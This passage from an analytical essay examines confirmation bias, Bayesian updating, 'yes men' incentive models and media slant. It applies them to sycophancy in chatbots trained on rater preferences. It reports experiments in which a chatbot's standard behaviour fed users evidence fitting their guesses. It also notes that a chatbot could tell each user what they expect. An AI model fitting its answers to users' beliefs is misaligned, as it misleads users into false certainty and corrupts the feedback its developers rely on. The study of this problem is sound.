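| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Since either method could be paired with either finding, a difference in quality between the methods can't explain this preference. But Koehler's rational judge would also prefer the agreeing study, so the ratings fit both bias and rational judgment. They fit less well with the researchers' suggestion that people accept confirming evidence at face value, because opponents gave even the study on their own side a slightly unfavorable rating.

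The claim about polarisation may be more damaging to the rational account. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. By the figures in section 3, two conflicting reports from equally trusted sources cancel out, so neither group should have moved.

The students reported their own change of attitude, which is a weak measure because they had just written essays explaining their ratings, and doing that may make someone feel surer of a view that hasn't moved. Later researchers asked people for their attitudes before and after they saw the evidence and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that did this found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial bias in how people rated essays,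 but the polarisation they observed on capital punishment was in self-reported change. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that moderates sometimes become extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar ratings. The self-reported changes were even larger, at 2.6 points for supporters and 3.1 for opponents. However, they object that everyone in the original study read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group for measuring its effect. Their full experiment randomly assigned 686 people to one of six combinations of reports, ranging from two against deterrence to two in favour. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, going from two reports against to two in favour raised support for the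 death penalty in both groups, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents on a seven-point scale.

Supporters of the death penalty moved 0.33 points for each report against their view and almost nothing for each report in favour of it, which is the reverse of what biased assimilation predicts. This is good evidence against the idea that unwelcome facts strengthen people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that people weigh both sides equally. Supporters also have little room to move up a seven-point scale, so the scale may have hidden an effect of agreeable reports.

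### Scientists and single arguments

Koehler found the preference described in section 3 in two groups of people trained to judge evidence. Advanced graduate students in the sciences assessed research reports in a laboratory, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue did so in a survey. The preference was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

Koehler's model predicts that the gap in trust between an agreeing and a disagreeing source grows with the strength of the judge's belief. With the reliability figures from section 3, the gap is about 5 points for a judge who is 60% sure, 15 for one who is 80% sure and 24 for one who is 95% sure. But people with strong beliefs usually also care more about being right, so motivated reasoning predicts the same pattern.

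Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict what a study would find before they read the report. Those whose prediction was confirmed rated the study's method more highly. Few people have much at stake in such a prediction, which suggests that prior belief alone can produce a preference for studies that match it, although some participants may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed being right.

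Edwards and Smith studied what people do when they evaluate an argument. They had 112 students at the University of Michigan rate 45 statements of opinion, then chose seven issues on which supporters and opponents were about equal in number and said they knew about the same amount. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 short arguments, one for and one against on each issue, while a computer timed them. Each argument had a single premise, such as the argument that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. The students then listed the thoughts that each conclusion had brought to mind.

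The design could separate three explanations. If supporters and opponents simply remember different facts, they should have as many thoughts about an argument they agree with as about one they don't. Ziva Kunda had suggested that people search their memories for support for their own side in either case, which implies that both kinds of argument should also take the same time. Edwards and Smith proposed that an unwelcome argument makes people do an additional, deliberate search for objections. This third explanation predicts the longer reading times and additional refutations mentioned in section 4.

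These results are harder to explain by source reliability, because the arguments had no named author and the premises were hard to dispute. Two people may still rate the same argument differently because their values differ, for example over how much the execution of an innocent person matters. Emotional conviction also affected the size and form of the bias, but this may not be evidence of motive. On all seven issues, people with stronger feelings also said they knew more, so they may have had more objections to find. Edwards and Smith say it is an open question whether a motive triggers the search for objections.

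### Rating one way and updating another

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured how people rated arguments and how the same people's opinions changed. At the University of California, San Diego, 124 students gave their views on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. They then read six arguments on each of three issues. On one issue all the arguments favoured a policy, on another all were against, and on the third they were evenly split. The students rated every argument and then gave their views on all six issues again.

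As usual, the more strongly students supported a policy, the higher they rated the arguments for it and the lower they rated those against it, whether they saw one side or both. But their opinions followed the evidence. On average, they became more favourable after six arguments in favour, less favourable after six against, and did not change after a mixture. Higher-rated arguments changed opinions more, whatever the student's starting view.

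Bardolph and Coulson interpret this as Bayesian updating. Opinions moved in the right direction, but the experiment can't show that they moved by the right amount, since nobody knows how much a 120-word argument about school uniforms ought to move a reader. Opinions also drifted towards the middle of the scale on issues the students read nothing about, which is expected when people answer the same question twice and their answers contain some random error. Once the researchers allowed for this drift, students with strong convictions changed no more on the issues they had read about than on the others. Either a strong prior or stubbornness would explain that result.

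Guess and Coppock also stress that people can update on evidence even while rating it poorly. This matters because a preference label records the kind of judgment in which experimenters consistently find a large gap, not the change in belief, where they find little sign of bias.

### A message that should change nobody's trust

Experimenters can tell people exactly how reliable a piece of evidence is, then use Bayes' rule to work out what they should believe. Little and Nunnari report that in such experiments people generally move in the right direction, but not by the right amount. It is less clear whether they favour good news. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, lists earlier experiments, of which three found that people respond more to good news than to bad, and five didn't. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's political beliefs after new evidence with a Bayesian benchmark, and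 reports that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to it. This counts against the theory that clever people are better at rationalising their side's views.

Thaler's experiment doesn't require knowing people's priors. Participants answer a question about a number, such as a crime rate, with a figure that they think is as likely to be too low as too high. They then see a message that places the true answer either above or below their figure. The message comes either from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants estimate the probability that it came from True News.

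By their own account, the answer is equally likely to be above or below their figure. True News will therefore send "above" half the time, and so will Fake News. The message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a Bayesian's trust should not change whichever message arrives. A Democrat and a Republican may give very different figures, but each receives a message about their own figure, so it is equally uninformative to both. Thaler models someone who is also influenced by what they want to believe as follows:

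log-odds of True News = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the message being true − appeal of it being false)

The number φ measures how susceptible a person is to their wishes, and it is zero for a Bayesian. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is also zero, and a Bayesian's trust in welcome and unwelcome messages can differ only because of the last term.

About 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees, climate change and gun laws. They thought messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two. A preregistered replication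 with new participants a year later gave the same findings.

The effect is moderate. If people start at 50% and the 9 points divide evenly, the wish adds about 0.18 to the log-odds, compared with 0.62 for a check that is right 65% of the time. Suppose a noisy rater has a 70% belief in a false claim that their party favours, makes one check of that accuracy, and adds the same 0.18 for the wish. They will pick the false answer in about 68% of comparisons, compared with 64.6% for a rater with no stake in the claim.

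The result depends on people giving their true midpoint. Suppose a partisan thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is above the figure they gave, perhaps because they chose a more moderate number to look reasonable. If they are Bayesian, they should trust an "above" message at 54.5% and a "below" message at 45.5%, which is the whole 9-point gap. So a small error would be enough, as long as people in both parties gave figures less favorable to their party than their true midpoints. Thaler considers this possibility and finds that misreporting by people with lopsided beliefs doesn't account for the results. His explanation is more plausible, but by a smaller margin than the precision of the estimate suggests.

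Thaler's experiment is the clearest evidence here that people let their wishes affect whom they trust. We learn much less from it about a rater who has no stake in the answer. The design deliberately removes the influence of prior belief, so it can't detect someone who discounts evidence only because it is surprising, or who counts the same belief twice.

### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari object that real political information rarely states whether the truth lies above or below your best guess. Their test relies instead on the principle from section 4 that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. If learning that your party supports a policy makes you read the arguments about it less fairly, that news should have more effect when it comes before the arguments than after them.

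In their first study, participants read about real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether these came before or after reasons for or against the proposition. Participants rated reasons that fitted their prior view as more persuasive, and an endorsement from their own party influenced their vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour. Endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. People were also no better at remembering the reasons that suited their party. Participants therefore showed the classic gap in ratings without the order effect expected of motivated readers, which is good evidence that the gap alone doesn't reveal a motive.

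In the second study, the researchers left out the parties and told each participant to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. About half of the increase came from beliefs that drifted towards the assigned side during reading. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning may come mostly from arguing, and less from party loyalty. *Confronting Core Issues*, which used the language model GPT-3 to tailor counter-arguments to each person's deepest political commitments, reports a compatible finding that attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

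An order effect doesn't prove a motive, however. The forgetful judge in section 5 and Rabin and Schrag's misreader are both sensitive to order, and neither prefers a particular outcome. People also tend to remember the first and last items in a list best. The absence of an order effect in the first study is therefore weak evidence against misreading and forgetting too, though a small amount of either might not show with one endorsement and a few reasons to read.

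Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compare how people respond to the same information presented as a fact and as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less in response to the fact, especially if it was unfavourable to their side. Lilley and Wheaton reason that people have less incentive to resist a hypothetical. But people may also respond less to the fact because they doubt it, which they can't do when asked to suppose it is true. Lilley and Wheaton note that it may be rational to discard information that is far from one's prior, so the comparison only tests for motive if people believe the facts they are told.

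### Choosing which expert to ask

People accused of confirmation bias often choose sources that agree with them, as well as judging those sources favourably. Montanari and Nunnari (2023), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, studied the choice of source with 201 Americans, who had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and earned a dollar if one randomly chosen guess was right. The urn held ten balls, of which six or eight were blue, so the experimenters set the prior. Before guessing, each participant had to consult either a Blue Expert or a Red Expert. An expert who knew the ball's colour reported it truthfully, and an uninformed expert always named their own colour.

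When most of the balls are blue, the Blue Expert is the agreeable source. The Blue Expert can be wrong only when the ball is red, which is the less likely case, so if both experts are equally well informed, the agreeable one is the better choice. The contrary expert becomes the better choice only if they are sufficiently more reliable. In two treatments, both experts had a 50% chance of being uninformed. In the other two, this chance was 70% for the Blue Expert and only 30% for the Red. Applying the formulas in Montanari and Nunnari's 2019 working paper to each treatment gives the best achievable accuracy with each expert, which can be set beside what people chose:

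| Blue balls | Reliability | Accuracy with Blue Expert | Accuracy with Red Expert | Chose Blue Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Equal | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | Equal | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 of 10 | Red better | 72% | 82% | 24% |
| 8 of 10 | Red better | 86% | 80% | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people chose the agreeable expert, as a Bayesian would. When the Red Expert was more reliable, about three quarters chose that expert, whether or not that was the better choice. It was a mistake in the last treatment, which had eight blue balls, because a "red" from the Red Expert wasn't strong enough evidence to overturn the prior. A participant who consulted that expert could do no better than guess blue every time.

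People seem to have followed a simple rule of asking the more reliable expert and paying little attention to the number of blue balls. If they had generally preferred agreeable sources, they would have made the opposite choice in the last two treatments, so the results count against that explanation. But the results don't show that people are good Bayesians either. In the last treatment, participants would have guessed more accurately by ignoring the experts and always guessing blue.

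Participants also used the advice unevenly. If the Blue Expert says "red", the ball must be red, because an uninformed Blue Expert always says "blue". With eight blue balls and equally reliable experts, 14.5% of participants who got this answer still guessed blue. They may have been reluctant to give up the favoured colour, or may not have seen why the answer was conclusive.

Gary Charness and colleagues had earlier varied the kind of bias, which changed which source was best. In some treatments a biased source could give a wrong answer, and in others it could withhold an answer but not give a wrong one. If you expect blue, a source that reports some red balls and is otherwise silent is more useful than one that reports only blue, because it can change your mind. According to Montanari and Nunnari, Charness and colleagues attributed people's mistakes to the difficulty of working out how useful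 a source's answer is.

Both experiments gave people a prior that they had learned a minute earlier and had no reason to care about. Participants underused it, which is the base-rate neglect described in section 2 and the opposite of the error that critics attribute to raters. People may treat a count of coloured balls quite differently from a belief they have held since childhood, and neither experiment can show whether they would neglect such a belief.

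## What happens when the answerer knows what the judge believes

In the experiments with coloured balls, the experts followed fixed rules and gained nothing when a participant consulted them. Employees and news outlets, however, gain when a judge thinks well of their work, and they can often guess what the judge already believes. That gives them a reason to report what the judge expects to hear, and even a judge who reasons perfectly can reward them for it.

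### Workers who report what the boss thinks

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), an early account of this in the workplace, the economist Canice Prendergast argued that workers learn to agree with their supervisors because firms need to make them work hard. This can happen even if the supervisors don't enjoy flattery.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the set-up using a boss who needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has only her own rougher estimate to compare it with. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can encourage effort only by paying the worker more when his estimate is close to hers.

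A yes/no example shows why this works and how it fails. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, the boss's opinion of it is right 70% of the time, and a worker who investigates gets it right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and the boss pays the worker a bonus whenever his report matches her opinion. A worker who guesses earns the bonus half the time. One who investigates and reports honestly earns it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, so the bonus rewards work even though the boss can't check the claim.

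Now suppose the worker also gets a hint of the boss's opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The hint is right about her opinion 75% of the time, so reporting it earns him the bonus that often. When the hint and his finding conflict, there is a 65% chance that the boss agrees with the hint, so he does best to report the hint instead of his finding. Any hint that is right more than 62% of the time has this effect, and a worker who has one has no reason to investigate. The boss pays more bonuses but learns less. An honest report would have let her be right 80% of the time, but a report based on the hint leaves her at 70%, because it only tells her, imperfectly, what she already thought.

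A judge who pays a worker a bonus when his report matches her opinion is reasoning soundly as long as he can't tell what she thinks, because a diligent worker's report will match her opinion more often than a guess will. But if he can tell what she thinks, the same bonus rewards him for figuring out her opinion.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. On a flat wage, a worker gains nothing by echoing the boss or by working hard. But if he looks into the problem half-heartedly and is right 75% of the time, he is still more useful to her than the yes man. Prendergast also finds that the incentive to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

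But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that the best contracts can secure both effort and truthful reports. To see how, suppose the boss asks the worker for the hint as well as the finding. She uses the two to work out how likely she was to hold each opinion, and pays him according to the accuracy of that probability, using the squared penalty from section 2. He can't improve the forecast by lying about either, and investigating still raises his expected pay. If the hint is that she believes the claim, a finding in favour raises the probability from 75% to 83%, and a finding against lowers it to 65%. But she has to know how reliable the hint and the finding are, which is hard for someone who can't check the answer.

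Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, study workers who compete for promotion instead of a bonus. A contest for promotion is closer to a preference label, which also records only a winner. They find that workers agree with their supervisor too much when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. One of their remedies is to have a committee evaluate the workers, so that each supervisor's opinion matters less.

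According to the blog post, Prendergast's model doesn't explain why real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. A boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. One explanation is that these bosses have bosses too, who may think poorly of managers whose staff disagree with them. Chatbot users also reveal their opinions, though usually for more innocent reasons, like the user in section 1 who asked about their beard.

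An adviser may distort his advice even if he wants almost the same thing as the person he advises. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser knows more than the decision-maker about several projects, and the decision-maker can reject them all. Their only conflict is that the adviser doesn't take into account how much the decision-maker would gain by rejecting them. If that gain is moderate, he tends to recommend projects that look better to her, even when another would be better for both.

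### News outlets that report what readers expect

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply a similar idea to the news. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information or poor judgment. A newspaper that wants to be trusted will therefore hesitate to print the story, even if it believes the evidence. In the model, readers want only the truth and owners want only profit, so neither prefers slanted news.

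Suppose readers think a claim is 70% likely to be true. A high-quality outlet always learns the truth and reports it. A normal outlet gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, and may report the opposite of that signal. Readers can't tell which kind of outlet they are reading, and an outlet's future profits rise with their trust. No later event reveals the truth.

Readers expect a high-quality outlet to support the claim in 700 of 1,000 such stories. They expect an honest normal outlet to support it in only 620, because its errors are spread over true and false claims. Supporting the claim is therefore a slight sign of quality. If half of all outlets are high quality, readers put the chance that an outlet is high quality at 53% if it supports the claim and 44% if it denies it.

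A normal outlet whose signal contradicts the readers can gain trust by misreporting it. But if normal outlets always did this, only high-quality outlets would ever deny the claim, and a denial would prove an outlet's quality. Normal outlets would then want to deny it. The balance lies where both reports earn equal trust, which happens when a normal outlet also supports the claim 700 times in 1,000. It gets 380 contrary signals and has to misreport 80 of them, or 21%. In general, with readers' prior θ and signal accuracy π, the share is

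(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

If readers were 75% sure of the claim, the share would rise to 29%. If they were 70% sure but the signals were right 90% of the time, it would fall to 12%. The proportion of high-quality outlets makes no difference, so long as there are some.

Most of the signals that the normal outlet misreports are correct, so its reports are right 77.9% of the time instead of 80%. A reader with no newspaper would expect to be right 70% of the time, so the slant removes about a fifth of the accuracy the outlet would otherwise add.

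The outlet doesn't benefit either. Readers know that normal outlets slant their reports and allow for it, so neither report changes their trust. They are also willing to pay less for a less accurate newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that, where high-quality outlets are rare, both sides would be better off if something forced the outlet to be honest. A promise wouldn't be enough, because if readers believed it, a supporting report would again earn more trust than a denial, and the outlet would be tempted to break its promise. The proof doesn't cover markets where high-quality outlets are common, because honest reporting there would help readers identify the normal outlets, which would then lose trust.

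This kind of slant differs from the lean that helped a newspaper reader in section 5. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, distinguish distortion, where an outlet misstates or needlessly withholds what it knows, from filtering, where it has to choose among facts or reduce them to a summary. No reader can be better off with a distorted report than with a truthful one. A filtered report has to leave out some information, so a lean need not make it less useful.

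### When the truth comes out later

An outlet has less reason to misreport a signal if readers may find out the truth, because a report that turns out to be wrong shows that the outlet is not high quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that misreporting shrinks as readers become more likely to find out, and stops once that probability passes some threshold.

In the example, an outlet with a contrary signal thinks there is a 63% chance that the claim is false. Under their formulas, it does better to report what it thinks if the chance that the truth emerges is above about 38%. This assumes that half of all outlets are high quality, profits are proportional to trust, and the outlet starts from the same 70% belief as its readers. The threshold is about 51% if high-quality outlets are very rare.

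Competitors can also expose a false report. In the model, rival outlets that learn the truth have no reason to hide it, and with enough of them the first outlet reports honestly. Adding outlets with the same owner makes no difference if they are all of the same quality, because they confirm each other's reports. A chatbot user who checks an answer by asking the same chatbot again is much like a reader whose newspapers all have one owner.

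An outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side also reports honestly, because any slant that pleases one group puts off the other. If readers sort themselves by opinion, each group can end up with an outlet that slants towards it. A chatbot answers each user separately, so it could give each group the answer it expects without either seeing what the other was told.

Gentzkow and Shapiro collect suggestive evidence. When weather forecasters say there is a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time, and everyone finds out the next day. Weather may be a special case because people act on the forecast, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at the *New York Times* sports editors' predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000. The editors picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often. But Boston writers favoured their local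 team somewhat more than average. Television coverage before the 2000 presidential election treated the two candidates more equally in more competitive markets, although those markets may also differ in other ways.

### How much agreement is worth

A judge who suspects that some answers are fitted to their belief should give agreement less weight. Suppose a share s of answers simply repeat what the judge believes, and the rest are right with probability q. If the belief is true, an answer will agree with it with probability s + (1 − s)q. If it is false, the probability is s + (1 − s)(1 − q). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds on the belief by

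(s + (1 − s)q) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − q))

With q = 0.8, a judge who starts at 70% should respond as follows:

| Share of answers fitted | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Belief after agreement | Belief after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 90% | 37% |
| 21% | 2.3 | 84% | 37% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% | Never happens |

The second row describes the normal news outlet, since misreporting 21% of contrary signals has the same effect as fitting 21% of all reports. An answer that contradicts the judge is equally strong evidence however many answers are fitted, because a fitted answer never contradicts the judge.

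A judge who ignores the fitting will be overconfident. If half the answers are fitted and the judge takes them all at face value, their belief will rise to 90% after agreement and fall to 37% after contradiction. Answers will agree with the judge 81% of the time, so the judge's belief will average about 80% after one answer, when it should average no more than 70%.

This affects labels if raters consult such an assistant before they judge. Suppose the assistant agrees with the noisy rater who gives the false shaving claim 70%. If the rater assumes its answer is honest, their belief rises to 90%, and they pick the false answer in about 87% of comparisons, up from 64.6%. If they allow for the assistant fitting some answers to their belief, the figure is about 73%. It stays above 64.6% because half of the assistant's answers are honest, so its agreement is still some evidence.

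Repeated agreement from one source is surprisingly weak evidence for a judge's belief if the source may be fitting its answers to that belief. Suppose the source is equally likely to always do this or never do it, and that an honest source is right 80% of the time and makes a fresh attempt at the question each time. One agreeing answer then multiplies the odds that the judge is right by 1.5, and two multiply them by 1.58. Five in a row multiply them by only 1.33, because an honest source would probably have disagreed at least once. A judge who took all five at face value would multiply the odds by 1,024.

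The simplest way to make agreement informative again is for the user to keep their opinion out of the question, as Prendergast's boss should. The user can also ask twice in separate conversations, once as a believer and once as a doubter. If half the answers are fitted to the user's stated view and the chatbot supports the claim both times, the odds that the claim is true rise sixfold. If it agrees with whichever view it is given, the user learns nothing about the claim but has good reason to think the answers are fitted.

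### Bayesian users of agreeable chatbots

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the psychologists Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths analyse a user who doesn't take these precautions. The user tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour and asks for more evidence. Instead of drawing examples from the world as it is, as an unbiased chatbot would, the agreeable chatbot draws them as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know the examples were chosen this way and applies Bayes' rule as if they were ordinary evidence. The argument doesn't require the user to have a confirmation bias.

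Suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that shaving thickens hair, and each tells the chatbot one view, chosen in proportion to their belief. So 70 say that it does and 30 say that it doesn't. The chatbot gives each person an example that is four times as likely under one view as under the other and that favours the view they stated 80% of the time. The 62 people who get an example for the claim rise to 90%, and the 38 who get one against it fall to 37%, so the average belief is still exactly 70%.

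The average would also be 70% if the claim were true, because the process doesn't depend on whether it is. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that the probability of favouring each hypothesis stays the same on average, however many rounds the conversation lasts. With an unbiased chatbot, 80 of the 100 would have received an example against this false claim, and the average would have fallen to about 48%.

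Each person's own belief does change. As the examples accumulate, those who began by stating the false view will mostly become certain of it, and the others will mostly become certain of the truth. A group of 100 unsure people ends up with about 70 sure of a falsehood and 30 sure of the truth, and all of them will think they have learned a great deal.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's number task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed twice more. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they increase by two. Four groups had chatbots with different instructions for choosing sequences or talking to the user, and a fifth had the chatbot's standard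 behaviour:

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to praise the participant | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The clearest difference is between random sequences and standard behaviour. More people dropped out of the random group, and 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating. Even if all of them had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the group would have found it. The random sequences also left people much less confident, which was reasonable because most were still wrong.

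The other results are weaker. The researchers predicted that sequences contradicting people's guesses would lead to more discoveries than sequences that fitted them, but the difference was not significant. They describe standard behaviour as statistically equivalent to deliberate confirmation, but for discovery they counted any gap smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that is twice the standard group's success rate. The 5.4-point increase in confidence is small, though it came after only two new sequences.

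All the sequences in the task satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot misled people by filtering the evidence, as a news outlet can, without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths warn that the task is abstract and has low stakes, and that people may hold political or social beliefs more firmly. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose participants trusted agreeable chatbots more and rated them as less biased, so users like these would not allow for the chatbot's tendency to agree.

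The experiment can't show why the standard chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths offer four explanations, one of which is training on raters' preferences. The chatbot may also have taken the user's guess as a request for examples of it, or continued the conversation in the most consistent way. Or the user's opinion may have changed how the model processed the question.

### How far a trained model resembles a yes man

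Preference training shares the main conditions of Prendergast's model. The developer wants true answers but in effect rewards answers that a rater approves of, and the rater often has only a rough opinion to compare them with. Raters rarely learn later which answer was true. According to Nyman and Cummins, strong opinions and little later information produce yes men.

The comparison with news outlets is weaker because their incentive comes from trust that readers carry over from one report to the next. That kind of trust gives a rater no reason to prefer one of two answers from the same model (section 3), though the rater may still prefer the one that matches their prior.

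Another difference is that the outlet and the worker work out what the judge will like and choose accordingly, while a trained model doesn't need to plan at all. Policy optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever made them score highly. Shapira and colleagues state the condition for amplification as a covariance between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. A model with no aims can meet that condition.

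Training involves no planning, but it can still distort answers more than Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet distorts its reports. The outlet stops at misreporting 21% of its contrary signals because readers would otherwise start to treat a denial as a sign of quality. A rater who sees one pair of answers doesn't know how often the model contradicts people, and so has no reason to give extra credit to a contradiction. A fitted reward model's scores also don't change as agreement becomes more common, unless developers collect new labels.

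The worker in Prendergast's model also has a finding to suppress. It is less clear whether a language model does, and the answer may vary by question. Batista and Griffiths cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a user's stated opinion can lead the later layers of a model to override facts it has learned. On other questions the model may never have learned the right answer, in which case it has nothing to suppress when it agrees with the user.

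The worker hears what his boss thinks, but a language model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It has the prompt, which may state the user's view, and the patterns it learned in training. Training can fit its answers to the views that users state and to beliefs that many raters share, but not to one rater's private opinions.

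## Whether raters' errors cancel when labels are pooled

One rater's mistaken belief about shaving does little harm if most other raters don't share it. This is one reason to pool labels from many people, but how well pooling works depends on why the raters make mistakes.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a common assumption in preference training, that each label is a noisy reading of a stable target. For any pair of answers, the target is the fixed probability that a careful judge would prefer the first. Real raters' judgments vary around that probability because raters skim, tire or misread. If this assumption holds, the noise averages out and enough labels will reveal the target.

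The other view is that raters share beliefs that push their labels the same way, so collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec objects that crowd statistics have often "treated people like physical particles". He thinks it matters more that some evidence is widely known and some is known only to small groups.

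### The shaving claim in a large pool

In the running example, the claim is false and each rater makes one check that is right 65% of the time. A noisy rater with a 70% prior on the claim picks the false answer in 64.6% of comparisons (section 2). If every rater has that prior, about 64.6% of the labels will favour the false answer, and collecting more labels only tends to bring the share closer to 64.6%.

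Suppose instead that half of the raters give the claim 70% and half give it 30%. For a rater at 30%, the posterior is 44.3% if the check comes out for the claim and 18.75% if it comes out against. The claim is false, so these happen 35% and 65% of the time, and the rater picks the false answer with probability

0.35 × 0.443 + 0.65 × 0.1875 = 0.155 + 0.122 = 0.277

The pooled rate is the average of the two groups, (0.646 + 0.277) / 2 = 0.462. That is a slight lean towards the truth. If all the raters are neutral, their posteriors are simply 65% and 35%, and the rate is

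0.35 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455

Opposite beliefs therefore almost cancel. The remaining difference of 0.7 points arises because raters with an opinion respond less to the check. The result of the check changes their chance of picking the false answer by about 26 points, compared with 30 for a neutral rater.

These rates look fairly close to one another, but they have very different effects on a majority vote. The table assumes that the developer draws raters at random and that they judge separately:

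| Raters' priors | Labels for the false answer | False answer wins with 11 labels | With 101 labels | With 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70% | 64.6% | 85% | 99.9% | Almost always |
| Half 70%, half 30% | 46.2% | 40% | 22% | 0.7% |
| All 50% | 45.5% | 38% | 18% | 0.2% |

With this check, a large pool will choose the false answer even if the shared belief is weak, as long as all the raters think the claim is more than about 55% likely to be true. The false answer can also win when only some raters share the belief. If the other raters are neutral, it wins once just under a quarter of the pool holds the 70% belief. If the others lean the opposite way, at 30%, about 60% of the pool must hold the 70% belief.

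### What the jury theorem requires

The classic argument for pooling is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Neutral raters fit the theorem well. Each is right only 54.5% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 of them is right 99.8% of the time.

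Raters who share the 70% belief seem to be an even clearer example of correlated errors. Each noisy rater is right 61.2% of the time over the 1,000 claims in section 2, but that average combines 72.3% on the 700 true claims with 35.4% on the 300 false ones. When one rater is wrong, the claim is more likely to be false, so the other raters are more likely to be wrong too.

Raters can make the same errors without talking to one another. The encyclopedia points out that voters who never meet still share evidence, concepts and habits of thought, and that these common causes make their errors coincide. Theorists can restore independence by considering only cases where the common causes are the same, such as claims that are false and widely believed. But in some of those cases the typical voter is wrong more often than right, so the theorem's other premise, competence, fails. The encyclopedia calls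 this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading, which is typically below 1. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the chance that a group is wrong approaches, as the group grows, the chance that whatever its members share pushes their accuracy below one half. In our example that chance is 30%, because the shared belief is false for 300 of the 1,000 claims.

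Pooling still improves the labels overall. One noisy rater gets about 506 of the 700 true claims and 106 of the 300 false ones right, or 612 in total. A very large pool gets 700 right, because it labels all the true claims correctly and all the false ones incorrectly. It behaves like the perfectly consistent believer in section 2, because averaging removes the noise.

The pool also makes the developer too confident. If voters are independent and each is right with probability a, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

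1 / (1 + ((1 − a) / a)^d)

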